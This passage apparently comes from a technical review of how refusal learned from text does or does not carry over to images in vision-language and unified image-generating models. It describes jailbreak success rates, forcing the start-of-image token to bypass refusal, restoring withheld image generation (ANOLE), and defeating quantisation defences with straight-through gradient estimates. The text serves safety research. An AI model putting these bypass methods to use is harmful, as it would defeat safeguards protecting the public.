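$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching position on a standard normal curve. The separation $d'$ measures how well refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The threshold $c$ falls when the model refuses more overall. With text only, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of harmful and 40.0% of harmless requests, so $c$ was about −0.52 and $d'$ about 1.54. With the blank image it refused 96.8% and 74.1%, which puts $c$ at −1.25 and $d'$ at 1.21. The model became much stricter, but no better at telling the two sets apart.

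The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. One version of LLaVA-1.5 went from refusing 61.8% of harmful requests to refusing 29.3%. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the blank image in most settings.

The dispute makes these results seem harder to reconcile with the ten-model study than they are. That study kept only requests that at least eight of its ten models refused as plain text, so refusals could not rise much. Zhang, Feng and colleagues used many borderline requests, where a small shift changes more answers. Both studies found that an image can matter even when its content matters little, which is also consistent with Chameleon refusing almost any question about an image.

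The content of an attack image can affect whether the attack succeeds. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful instruction fixed and replaced the related scenes in the image with unrelated ones. Attack success fell by about 12 percentage points on Qwen3-VL-8B, but they found no clear effect in the other models.

### The same request in two forms

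A fair test of transfer needs a text request and an image request that mean the same thing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, took 972 unsafe requests from MM-SafetyBench, a public benchmark that supplies each request both as text and as an image with text. All six models they tested refused less often when part of the request was in an image:

| Model | Refusal rate, text only | Refusal rate, image and text | Unrefused answers that engaged with the request |
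|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% | 83.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% | 97.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | – |

The average drop for the four open models, all adapter-based, was 31.6 points. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether this was because the image diluted the meaning of the request and made it less harmful. They compared the two versions of each unsafe request using GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, which rated the intent as the same in 97% and 98% of cases. The researchers also used GPT-5.4-mini to examine the answers that were not refusals. Between 83% and 98% of these addressed the harmful request fully or in part, and few were off-topic.

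The first check shows that a strong model can recover the meaning, but not that LLaVA can. The second check is more convincing because it uses the tested models' own answers, though only 25% of LLaVA-NeXT's answers fully addressed the request and another 69% did so in part. The percentages also don't fit the hundreds of unrefused answers in the main experiment, so the judge may have scored only a sample. Answers that engage with a request show that the model understood it, so the checks largely rule out a failure to see or read the image. They don't rule out that the model understood the request but failed to recognize the danger, which was the usual failure in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*.

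### Neurons that control refusal

Two lines of work examine the models' internals to find out whether images trigger the mechanism that refuses harmful text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* searches for individual neurons, defined as single numerical features at particular places in the network. Its researchers first used a simple classifier to reduce about a million candidates to some 2,000 whose activity differed between refused harmful requests and answered safe ones. They then replaced a candidate's activation with its average value on safe requests. They counted the candidate as a safety neuron if this made the model less likely to begin with a refusal and the change was large compared with that from 300 control neurons. Because other neurons can take over when one stops working, they silenced the confirmed neurons and repeated the search, for up to three rounds in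 all.

Tests with text requests identified 48 to 130 safety neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Tests with harmful images and a neutral instruction identified zero to nine. Silencing the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful text requests by 43 points on average, while silencing the visual ones changed it by about one point.

When the researchers silenced the text neurons and gave the models harmful pictures with the neutral instruction, refusal fell by about 20 percentage points from its average of 65%. Harmful images therefore trigger refusal learned from text to some extent, through some of the same neurons. This does not account for all refusals of images, and the researchers found no comparable group of neurons to explain the rest.

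The researchers also removed whole directions from the activations and concluded that text safety occupies about five directions and visual safety at least 50. This contrast is weaker than it sounds. In four of the five models, removing five text directions cut refusal by only 2 to 7 points, so the effect levelled off while still small. For images, removing 50 directions from Qwen2.5-VL cut refusal by 53 points, but removing 50 random directions cut it by 25. More than 80% of the harmful images in the search also came from a single dataset.

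### Refusal directions taken from text

A refusal direction summarises the difference between a model's internal state when it refuses and when it complies. To compute one, researchers choose a layer and record the activation vector $h$ at the last token of each prompt. If $R$ is the set of vectors for harmful requests that the model refused and $A$ the set for harmless requests that it answered, the direction is the difference between the two averages:

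$$d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{h \in R} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{h \in A} h$$

Dividing $d$ by its length gives a unit vector $\hat{d}$. The dot product $h \cdot \hat{d}$ measures how far an input lies along this direction, and adding a positive multiple of $\hat{d}$ to $h$ pushes the model towards refusal.

Zhang, Li and colleagues used a direction of this kind, taken from text alone, to test whether the refusal mechanism still works when an image is present. They shifted the activations of harmless image requests along this direction until the model refused, and used the typical size of that shift to estimate the refusal boundary. A shift of that size made the four open models refuse 68% to 92% of harmless image requests. The models refused at most 8% after an equal shift in the opposite direction, and at most 18% after a shift at right angles.

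Zhang, Li and colleagues then measured how many unsafe requests cross the boundary without help. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% did so as text and 42.6% with an image. In LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 31.9% and zero. They conclude that the refusal mechanism remains intact but image requests fall short of the boundary. Their fix, representation calibration, trains the model to move unsafe image requests past the boundary while leaving harmless ones where they are. It raised the average refusal rate for unsafe image requests to 99% and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by less than 2%.

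The pushing experiment supports only half of the premise. It shows that a strong enough refusal signal makes the model refuse even when the prompt contains an image. But the researchers added that signal themselves, and the model refused prompts with harmless images too, as they intended. Their method also leaves out harm that exists only in the image and that nobody could express as a text request.

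D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, provide better evidence on the other half of the question. In a preliminary test, they asked three models to caption safe and unsafe images, and amplified what each image already contributed along a refusal direction taken from text. Unsafe images drew more refusals than safe ones at most layers, whereas a direction unrelated to visual harm should have raised refusals equally for both. However, the method worked well only under three conditions.

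First, steering must be applied at the right layer. At layer 10 of Gemma 3, it made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. Second, it must have the right strength, because strong steering makes models refuse safe images and damages their other abilities. Third, it must correct for what D'Incà and colleagues call modality misalignment, in which images as a group can lie far along the refusal direction, whether or not they are harmful.

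Suppose the model's activations average (4, 5) on refused text requests and (1, 1) on answered ones. The difference is (3, 4), with length 5, so $\hat{d}$ is (0.6, 0.8). A safe photo at (5, 5) scores 7 along this direction and an unsafe one at (6, 6) scores 8.4. Both scores are positive, so both photos look like cases for refusal. D'Incà and colleagues correct for this by running plain images of random colours through the model and subtracting their average activation. If that average is (5.5, 5.5), the safe photo scores −0.7 and the unsafe one +0.7. The method steers only inputs with a positive score, so it steers only the unsafe photo. Without the correction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images.

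D'Incà and colleagues then tested a method that meets all three conditions on five models. Refusal rates rose in every one, without any harmful images for training:

| Model | Unsafe images, before | Unsafe images, after | Safe images, after | Unsafe videos, before | Unsafe videos, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% | – | – |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% | 28.8% | 69.2% |
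| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% | 28.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 78.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary image questions stayed about the same in four models, but Qwen3.5's fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images.

The difference between safe and unsafe images makes this result persuasive. A direction computed only from text can sort images by harm, so these models must represent some harm in a form that text and images share. They still captioned most of the unsafe images before the intervention, so at least part of the problem is a failure to refuse. The need for the correction also fits the blank-image result, since in both cases an image with no content moves the model along the scale that governs refusal.

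*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that images and text with the same meaning produce rather different activations at the layers where refusal arises. Adding the text's activations to the image's made models safer on toxic images, although this also gives the model the harmful meaning as text.

### How far this carries to a shared discrete stream

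None of the models in these experiments is known to use a shared discrete stream. D'Incà and colleagues explicitly assume a model with an image encoder, a projection and a language model. The ten models in the other study all answer only in text. That study labels four of them (two versions of Qwen3.5, GLM-4.1V and Gemma 4) "natively multimodal", but the label refers to how their developers trained them, not to discrete image codes.

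The only direct result for a shared discrete stream is in a footnote by Rando and colleagues. They computed a refusal direction in Chameleon-7B from text prompts. Removing it cut the refusal rate from 77.5% to 2.5%, with an attack success rate of 81.3%. They could not identify a refusal direction with this method when they used image inputs, and they give no further details.

One explanation is that Chameleon represents images and text separately. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) compared image and text activations in six models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. In Chameleon, the median similarity was below 0.10 at every layer. In Emu3, it started near 0.2 and fell to zero in the last layers, while in LLaVA it rose to 0.5. Grouping the activations by similarity put images and text in entirely separate groups in both Chameleon and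 Emu3.

Information from an image still reaches the text in these models, largely through one token, the marker that ends the image. When Serra and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to that marker, Chameleon-7B's score for captioning photos fell from 0.48 to 0.04. Blocking attention to the image tokens lowered it only to 0.27. Copying the marker's activation from a picture of one animal into a picture of another changed the model's preferred answer in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. In LLaVA, the same information is spread over many image tokens, and copying the marker's activation had no effect.

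Refusal in Chameleon may thus depend on whether that one token conveys an image's harmfulness as well as its content. If it conveys "a pipe bomb" as clearly as "a cat", refusal learned from text could respond to it. Nobody appears to have tested this. The near-right angles do not rule out a direction for harm that images and text share, because a large constant difference between the two can hide a smaller shared direction. D'Incà and colleagues had to subtract such a difference in adapter-based models.

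Rando and colleagues may also have failed for a more ordinary reason. Finding a refusal direction requires both refused and answered inputs, and Chameleon refused more than nine in ten of the image questions in the three of Peng and colleagues' tasks that have published refusal rates. If it refuses nearly everything that comes with an image, there are few answered cases to compare with the refused ones. Comparing average activations does work on Chameleon's image inputs for other purposes. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) used this method to find a direction that separates images from text in both sizes of the model, and changing activations along it affected the model's reasoning. The footnote is therefore weak evidence that Chameleon has no shared representation of harm. Rando and colleagues also found that circuit breakers, a defence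 trained only on text, worked against jailbreak images, but the harmful request in those attacks was still in words.

Tar may behave differently from Chameleon. The model most like Tar in Serra and colleagues' study is VILA-U. Like Tar, it converts images to discrete codes, uses features that link images with captions, and started from a finished language model. Its image and text activations mixed in the later layers, as LLaVA's did. This suggests that training history and the kind of image tokenizer matter more than whether image tokens are discrete, and that results from adapter-based models are a better guide to Tar than to Chameleon or Emu3. A direct test would take a refusal direction from text in each model, subtract the average activation for plain coloured images, and measure whether harmful pictures score higher than harmless ones.

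## Does refusal learned from text stop harmful image output?

The third premise is that refusal also applies to the images a model generates. Refusing is especially difficult here because models refuse in words, and a picture consists of image codes. A model therefore has to decline before it starts generating the image, when it can judge only the request.

### The start-of-image token

In a shared discrete stream, the choice between refusing and drawing comes down to whether the model writes a word or the start-of-image token. Let $c$ be the sequence so far, $s$ the start-of-image token and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the image codes. The probability of a particular picture is then

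$$p(s, x_1, \dots, x_N \mid c) = p(s \mid c) \prod_{k=1}^{N} p(x_k \mid c, s, x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})$$

Refusal training mainly lowers the first factor, $p(s \mid c)$, for harmful requests. The other factors determine what the picture shows, and refusal training changes them only as a side effect, because a refusal contains no image codes.

Suppose training cuts $p(s \mid c)$ from 0.95 to 0.01 for some harmful request. The model will then draw the picture about once in a hundred tries. But if the surrounding software inserts the start-of-image token, that probability no longer matters and the model draws the picture every time. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Janus-Pro's standard image mode works this way. Harmon's image generation always outputs an image, so developers cannot train it to decline in words.

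This may be one reason the open unified models in Uni-SafeBench never refused to generate an image. A company that hosts its own model can let the model respond with either text or an image. People who run a downloaded model control how each response begins, so a text refusal gives little protection against them.

### The same harm in seven tasks

Lee and colleagues built UniSAFE to test whether a model's safety depends on the form of the request. Its 6,802 cases cover seven tasks. Four require image output: generating an image from text, editing one, combining two, and editing one over four turns. The other three require text output: answering a written request, following an instruction written in an image, and answering a question about an image.

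For each subcategory of harm, the researchers started from 20 short descriptions, such as one of a knife attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed each one in an everyday setting to produce a target, then wrote a version of the target for each task. In the editing and combining tasks, every input looks harmless by itself and the harm appears only in the result. Two experts reviewed each set of cases, and a third settled disagreements.

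The four image tasks share one set of 781 harmful targets, and the three text tasks share a different set of 1,226. Cybersecurity, privacy and economic harm, for example, appear only in the text set. The wording also differs, because the text requests disguise the harm as an ordinary job such as translating or summarising. Comparisons between image and text output are therefore less exact than comparisons within either group.

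The table gives attack success rates as percentages. It combines two Qwen models, one for images and one for text, and leaves out UniLiP, which Lee and colleagues tested only on images.

| Model | How it makes images | Text to image | Edit | Combine | Multi-turn | Text to text | Writing in image | Image and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 12.7 |
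| Gemini 2.5 | Undisclosed, separate model from text | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 26.5 | 36.0 |
| Qwen-Image / Qwen2.5-VL | Diffusion | 73.1 | 57.4 | – | 53.9 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 43.6 |
| Janus-Pro | Discrete codes, one at a time | 64.1 | – | – | – | 50.3 | 22.6 | 36.3 |
| Show-o | Discrete diffusion | 60.6 | – | – | – | 15.5 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Show-o2 | Flow matching | 65.8 | – | – | – | 54.1 | 13.2 | 39.9 |
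| BAGEL | Rectified flow | 66.8 | 55.0 | – | 60.2 | 54.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 |
| BLIP3-o | Diffusion, frozen language model | 61.6 | – | – | – | 47.7 | 47.5 | 44.7 |
| Nexus-GEN | Diffusion | 42.6 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 19.4 | 43.1 | 42.5 | 41.9 |
| OmniGen2 | Diffusion | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 | 44.3 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| SEED-X | Diffusion | 57.8 | 44.4 | – | 23.0 | 45.1 | 8.8 | 26.8 |
| UniPic2.0 | Diffusion | 65.3 | 54.9 | – | 42.7 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 44.2 |
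| UniWorld-V1 | Diffusion | 59.6 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 36.0 | 49.8 | 47.2 | 43.3 |

Attack success was higher for text-to-image than for text-to-text requests in every row except Nexus-GEN's, where the two rates were almost equal. The rates depend heavily on the judge. For Janus-Pro's text answers, the three judges put attack success at 37.8%, 48.4% and 64.8%. But all three gave Janus-Pro a higher rate for images, by 11 to 16 percentage points, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than the rates themselves.

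The gap between image and text results is weaker evidence about refusal than it looks. Lee and colleagues found no working refusals in any of the open models, so a difference in refusal can hardly explain why Janus-Pro's attack success rate was 64.1% on images and 50.3% on text. Much of Show-o's gap, the largest in the table, probably comes from a difference in skill. Its small language model, Phi-1.5, may write too poorly to produce harmful text. Show-o's successor, which uses Qwen2.5 instead, had an attack success rate of 54.1% on the same text requests.

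Refusal learned from text is also unreliable against harmful text requests that look like routine work. Qwen2.5-VL responded safely to nearly all the malicious text requests in Uni-SafeBench but failed on almost half of those in UniSAFE, which are disguised this way.

### Who refuses, the model or the system?

Only GPT-5 and Gemini refused often enough for Lee and colleagues to study their refusals. They separated system-level refusals, in which the service returns an error or nothing at all, from model-level refusals, in which the model writes that it will not comply. For text output, most of GPT-5's refusals were model-level, while most of Gemini's were system-level. For image output, all refusals from both were system-level.

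These two services therefore offer no evidence that a refusal learned by the model stops harmful images. Lee and colleagues suggest that extra safety filters operate during image generation. But outsiders can't see what happens before an error message, and a service might also return one after the model has declined.

Lee and colleagues show the refusal rates only in a chart, but their severity scores allow a rough calculation. They rate a refusal 0, a harmless response 1, a moderately harmful one 2 and a highly harmful one 3. Let $r$ be the share of requests refused, $a$ the attack success rate and $h$ the share of responses rated 3. If $a$ counts refused requests as failed attacks, the average rating is

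$$\text{ARR} = (1 - r - a) + 2(a - h) + 3h = 1 - r + a + h$$

Since $h$ lies between zero and $a$, the published scores give a range for $r$. GPT-5 refused between 59% and 65% of text-to-text requests and between 48% and 74% of text-to-image requests. Those ranges overlap, so GPT-5 may have refused both kinds about equally often.

When the model did not refuse, more than 80% of its text answers were harmless, compared with at most about half of its images. A model writing text can answer part of a request or leave out the dangerous details, but an image generator may have less room for a partial answer, particularly when the harm is the subject of the picture.

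### Combining images and editing over several turns

Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.4% of the time for text-to-image requests and 34.8% of the time when the harm came from combining two harmless images. By the same calculation, GPT-5 refused between 8% and 43% of the combined-image requests, below the range for text-to-image requests. A filter that examines each input separately would not detect any harm in these cases. To refuse in words, a model would have to predict the harmful combination before drawing it.

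Gemini did worst on multi-turn editing, with an attack success rate of 53.9%. Lee and colleagues conclude that multi-turn editing and combining images are markedly riskier than conventional tasks for both commercial systems. Gemini's figures only partly support this for combining images. Its attack success rate was about the same as for text-to-image requests (43.5% against 44.0%), but the average severity was higher (1.62 against 1.32).

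Among the open models, requests to combine images or edit them over several turns mostly gave lower rates than text-to-image requests. Lee and colleagues suspect that these models often misunderstand the instructions and produce something arbitrary. If so, more capable models would be more dangerous on these tasks unless their developers also improved safety. Peng and colleagues found that safety was weakest in image editing among the seven tasks in Uni-SafeBench, which doesn't test combining images or editing over several turns.

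UniSAFE also includes a self-awareness score, which measures how often a model's rating of its own output as safe or unsafe matches the external judge's. Many models scored around 60%. Lee and colleagues cite cases in which a model recognised harm but did not prevent it, which would match the refusal failures seen with image input. The score is weak evidence of such recognition, because a model whose outputs are unsafe 60% of the time would score 60% by calling everything unsafe.

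### Modal aphasia

Aerni and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why safety may not carry over between words and pictures. A unified model can sometimes draw something accurately from memory but not describe it in words. They call this modal aphasia, after the medical term for losing the ability to produce or understand language.

In their first experiment, they used the ChatGPT website to ask GPT-5 to draw the posters of nine well-known films and, in separate conversations, to describe them. With help from Claude Opus 4.1, they made a checklist for each poster, graded the picture and the description against it three times, and corrected the checklists by hand. The pictures failed about 6% of the items and the descriptions about 45%. One description of a Harry Potter poster included Dumbledore, Snape and Draco Malfoy, none of whom appears on it.

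The setup somewhat favours the pictures. When the website produced several versions, the researchers kept the most accurate one. They also chose posters that they expected to be common in the model's training images but seldom described in detail in its training text. Neither choice seems enough to explain a sevenfold difference. But the result is weak evidence about shared discrete streams because GPT-5's design is undisclosed.

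For more control, Aerni and colleagues fine-tuned Janus-Pro and Harmon. They updated only the language network, which also produces text, so everything new the models learned was in that network. The first dataset paired 600 invented names with artificial portraits, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories. After training, both models drew mostly correct portraits from the names but did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the same people.

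The second dataset tested whether the models had learned general concepts or only memorised pictures. It had 840 images, each showing one of seven shapes in one of four positions, on a background with one of six colours and one of five patterns. Every shape, position, colour and pattern had a made-up name. After training on 80% of the combinations, the models could also draw most of the others, so they had learned how the individual words should affect a picture. They still could not reliably translate the words. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its images but scored below the 25% expected from guessing when asked which position a word meant.

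Harmon's results are less certain because the model writes poorly. As a check, Aerni and colleagues gave it simpler questions, including some that supplied the description in the prompt. It did better on these than on questions about what it had learned to draw, so poor writing explains only part of the problem.

All of this training used text as input and images as output, so no model was trained to describe what it had drawn. The results show that a single network can store knowledge that it uses to generate image codes but not words. The third premise depends on the reverse, that a rule learned in text fails to affect pictures, which these results don't show.

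### Text refusals and an unfamiliar phrase

Aerni and colleagues came closer to testing this in a further experiment on Janus-Pro, using feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They first trained the model to associate pictures of feet with an obscure phrase, "secondary balance units". They then trained it to refuse requests for pictures of feet, using 110 such requests, some deliberately misspelled, and 110 harmless ones. No example in this second stage contained image codes. The refusals were text only, and the responses to harmless requests stopped at the start-of-image token.

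The model refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word and none of the harmless requests. Text-only training can therefore teach a model to refuse image requests if the examples include such requests and the model can generate its own first token. The model refused an average of only 24% of requests that used the obscure phrase.

That average covers three training runs. Two never refused the phrase, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. A developer who didn't know the phrase couldn't have told which version was safer.

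Aerni and colleagues also inserted the start-of-image token, as Janus-Pro's standard image mode does. The model then drew recognisable feet for both the ordinary word and the phrase. Refusal training had changed whether the model started a picture, but it could still draw one.

The experiment used only one model, which generates discrete codes but reads images as continuous features. The researchers also planted the association themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often such phrases occur in real training data. And the low refusal rate for the phrase might have little to do with images, since a text-only model trained to refuse questions about feet might also miss an obscure synonym. Asking the trained model to write about "secondary balance units" would help show whether the low refusal rate is specific to images.

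Studies of vision-language models suggest that unlearning in one modality does not fully carry over to another, though these models produce only text. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) found that unlearning from text alone carried over poorly to questions that included an image, while unlearning with images carried over better to plain text. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025), models that had learned facts from images retained most of that knowledge when tested with images after unlearning from written descriptions. These results are less favourable to text-only training than those of Chakraborty and colleagues, who suppressed harmful answers in general rather than particular facts.

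### Training on the image codes

Developers can also change which image codes a model predicts, so that it draws something harmless even when software forces it to start a picture. Emu3's preference training acted on image codes, but not for safety. To make models safer, several groups have adapted concept removal, which fine-tunes a model to stop drawing a chosen subject.

Concept removal began with diffusion models, and the older methods don't transfer directly. In *EAR*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied one to Janus-Pro and found that it damaged the images without removing the concept. Training against the word "nudity" had no effect on prompts that said "naked". They attribute this partly to the language model, which separates related words more finely than the text encoders in diffusion models do. Their own method, which trains on many pairs of prompts with and without the concept,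 removed three test concepts from Janus-Pro at an average rate of 79%.

Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviate*, tested concept removal on two models with shared discrete streams. One was Emu3-Gen, and the other was Liquid, which adds image codes to a pretrained language model. They also tested Janus-Pro. Their method starts with a frozen copy of the model, which draws a picture from a harmful prompt $c$. At each position $k$ in that picture, the frozen copy scores the possible next codes twice, once with the harmful prompt and once with an empty prompt. Both times it sees the same image codes so far. If the logits are $z_k(c)$ and $z_k(\varnothing)$, the target for training is

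$$z_k^{\text{target}} = z_k(\varnothing) - \eta\,\big(z_k(c) - z_k(\varnothing)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. The difference in brackets shows which codes the harmful prompt makes more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely than they would be with no prompt at all.

Suppose there are three possible codes, with logits of (3, 1, 0) for the harmful prompt and (1, 1, 1) for the empty one. Given the harmful prompt, the model would choose the first code with 84% probability. With $\eta = 2$, the target logits are (−3, 1, 3), which reduce that probability to 0.2% and raise the third code's from 4% to 88%. The second code's probability only rises from 11% to 12%, because its logit is the same for both prompts.

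The method then trains a second copy of the model to match these probabilities at every position in the image. Matching the full set of probabilities works better than training on a single target code, because many image codes look nearly alike and a model could replace a suppressed code with a similar one.

The table shows the percentage of generated images in which an automatic detector found the unwanted content, before and after training. The adversarial prompts come from Ring-A-Bell, a set designed to defeat concept removal.

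| Model | Nudity, ordinary prompts | Nudity, adversarial prompts | Gore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 45.8 → 3.7 | 91.6 → 3.2 | 87.7 → 39.1 |
| Emu3-Gen | 45.9 → 5.0 | 82.1 → 11.6 | 86.9 → 56.8 |
| Janus-Pro | 62.1 → 18.1 | 55.8 → 1.1 | 94.7 → 77.8 |

These are large reductions for nudity. Simpler fine-tuning, which trained Liquid to answer a harmful prompt with an image made from a clean version of that prompt, left the rate for adversarial prompts at 45.3%. The percentages for adversarial prompts are consistent with a set of only 95 prompts, so 3.2% would mean three images. Image quality hardly changed on Janus-Pro but fell somewhat on Emu3-Gen.

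Gore was much harder to remove, though the detector also flags other inappropriate content, which may account for some of the remaining detections. Removing several things at once was also difficult. When Shakibania and colleagues removed one or two ordinary objects from Janus-Pro, the average detection rate was zero, but it was 47.6% when they removed five, and a safety policy would have to cover far more subjects than that.

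The result also depends on how the developer describes the concept. Emu3-Gen's average detection rate was 27.8% with a short prompt for nudity and 4.8% with a fuller description. The method acts on image codes but relies on words to choose them, so unfamiliar expressions could be a problem here too. Shakibania and colleagues have not yet tested attacks tailored to their defence.

Related methods exist for other designs. In *Closing the Safety Gap*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reduced sensitive detections from 158 to 5 in Infinity-2B. That model predicts images from coarse to fine and does not share a token stream with text. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) proposes changing the codebook.

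Training a shared network on image codes may have side effects. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) taught several unified models to draw particular subjects and measured how well they still understood images. Chameleon's scores fell the most, by 3.6 percentage points on average, while those of Janus-Pro and BAGEL barely changed. Training on understanding tasks also damaged Chameleon's image generation the most. Sharing all the weights evidently lets training in one modality disturb the other, but doesn't guarantee that safety carries over. Developers who remove a concept from a shared-stream model should therefore check that it still refuses harmful text requests.

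### Withholding image output

A developer can also release a model without image generation, as Meta did with Chameleon in June 2024. The company said "risks remain" despite its safety work, and hoped the release would encourage others to develop ways to detect and reduce them.

The safeguard did not last long. In July, *ANOLE* (Chern, Su and colleagues, 2024) presented a version of the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon that could generate images again. The team had trained fewer than 40 million parameters, under 0.6% of the model, on 5,859 images, which took about half an hour on eight graphics processors. So little training could hardly have taught the model to generate images from scratch. The released weights evidently still contained most of the ability to predict image codes that Chameleon had learned during its original training.

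Chern and colleagues judged Anole's images by looking at examples, so their paper doesn't show how closely Anole matches the model Meta withheld. They also warn that they did not train Anole's image generation to be safe. *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) later used Anole as its base model.

Withholding image output still works for a hosted model, because users never receive the weights. For a downloadable model, Anole suggests that the ability to generate images must be absent from the weights, not just disabled. Apertus 1.5 goes further than Chameleon because its released output layer has no image codes, but its other layers may retain some of that ability from early training.

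## Does turning images into discrete codes block gradient attacks?

The experiments so far used harmful requests and pictures that anyone could write or upload. An attacker who has a model's weights can also compute a jailbreak image, which is optimised to make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. In an adapter-based model, every step from the pixels to the answer is a smooth function, so the attacker can compute a gradient that shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it slightly would make a compliant answer more or less likely. The attacker then changes every pixel a little in the direction that makes compliance more likely, and repeats.

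Discrete image codes seem to block gradient attacks, because the nearest-code rule lets no gradient through. The attacker would then have to try codes one after another, much as attackers try words in text. In *Q-MLLM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) base a defence on this reasoning and say that quantisation "fundamentally disrupts gradient-based attacks".

Turning images into discrete codes makes a model safe only if attackers need gradients, quantisation actually removes them, and the search methods that remain are too weak to matter. All three assumptions are doubtful.

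### Attacks that need no image gradient

Many harmful images involve no optimisation. Xu and colleagues tested Apertus 1.5 and other models on MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful requests with ready-made images. The attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus and 28.5% on the 70-billion-parameter version. Emu3, which also reads images as discrete codes, gave safe responses to only 33.9% of the requests, the lowest rate in the comparison. Among the models with continuous image input, attack success ranged from 18.0% for Gemma 4 12B to 57.9% for Pixtral 12B. Differences in safety training probably explain much of this spread, but discrete codes gave no visible protection.

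The search that attackers use on text also works. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), looks for a short string of tokens that makes a model comply. It uses gradients as a rough guide to promising replacement tokens, then runs the model on hundreds of candidates to find the one that helps most. Rando and colleagues tried GCG on Chameleon-7B and got unsafe responses to 63.8% of their 80 requests, compared with 2.5% without an attack. Even if quantisation made images as hard to optimise as text, an attacker could still succeed more often than not.

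Gradients may not be the best tool for attacking text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences for language models, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They considered gradient methods unreliable for text and generally recommended automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers instead.

### How to get a slope from a step that has none

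Developers of image tokenizers face the same obstacle as attackers, because the encoder has to learn through the nearest-code rule. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator. It applies the rule normally when computing the model's output, but computes the gradient as if the rule had left the vector unchanged. If $h$ is the encoder's vector, $e$ the codebook entry that replaces it and $L$ the loss, which is the quantity the optimisation tries to reduce, the estimate is

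$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

The true value of the left side is zero almost everywhere. The right side is the slope just after quantisation, which is usually not zero.

Position 3 in the earlier worked example had the vector (1.4, 0.2). Its nearest code was $e_1 = (0, 0)$, and the border with $e_2 = (3, 0)$ lies where the first component is 1.5. Suppose the loss is $L = (3 - v)^2$, where $v$ is the first component of what the language model receives. Quantisation makes $v$ zero, so the loss is 9. Raising the vector's first component from 1.4 to 1.41 changes neither the code nor the loss, so the true gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction to follow.

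The straight-through estimator takes the slope at $v = 0$, which is −6, and applies it to the original vector. If each step subtracts 0.01 times the slope from the vector, the first step raises it from 1.4 to 1.46. The code is still 1 and the loss is still 9, but the estimated slope is still −6, so the second step raises the vector to 1.52. This is past the border, so the code becomes 2, $v$ becomes 3 and the loss falls to zero. The estimate was wrong at both 1.4 and 1.46, but following it still lowered the loss.

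Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this idea to attack image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They also generalised it, so that any smooth function that roughly resembles the blocked step can replace it when computing gradients. They call gradients obfuscated when a defence makes them useless without removing the underlying weakness. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

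One of the six, thermometer encoding, is an early method similar to image codes. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers designed an attack for these discrete inputs, and the classifier still labelled 50% of images correctly under it. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% at the same level of distortion by using a smooth approximation of the encoding.

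### The attack on Chameleon

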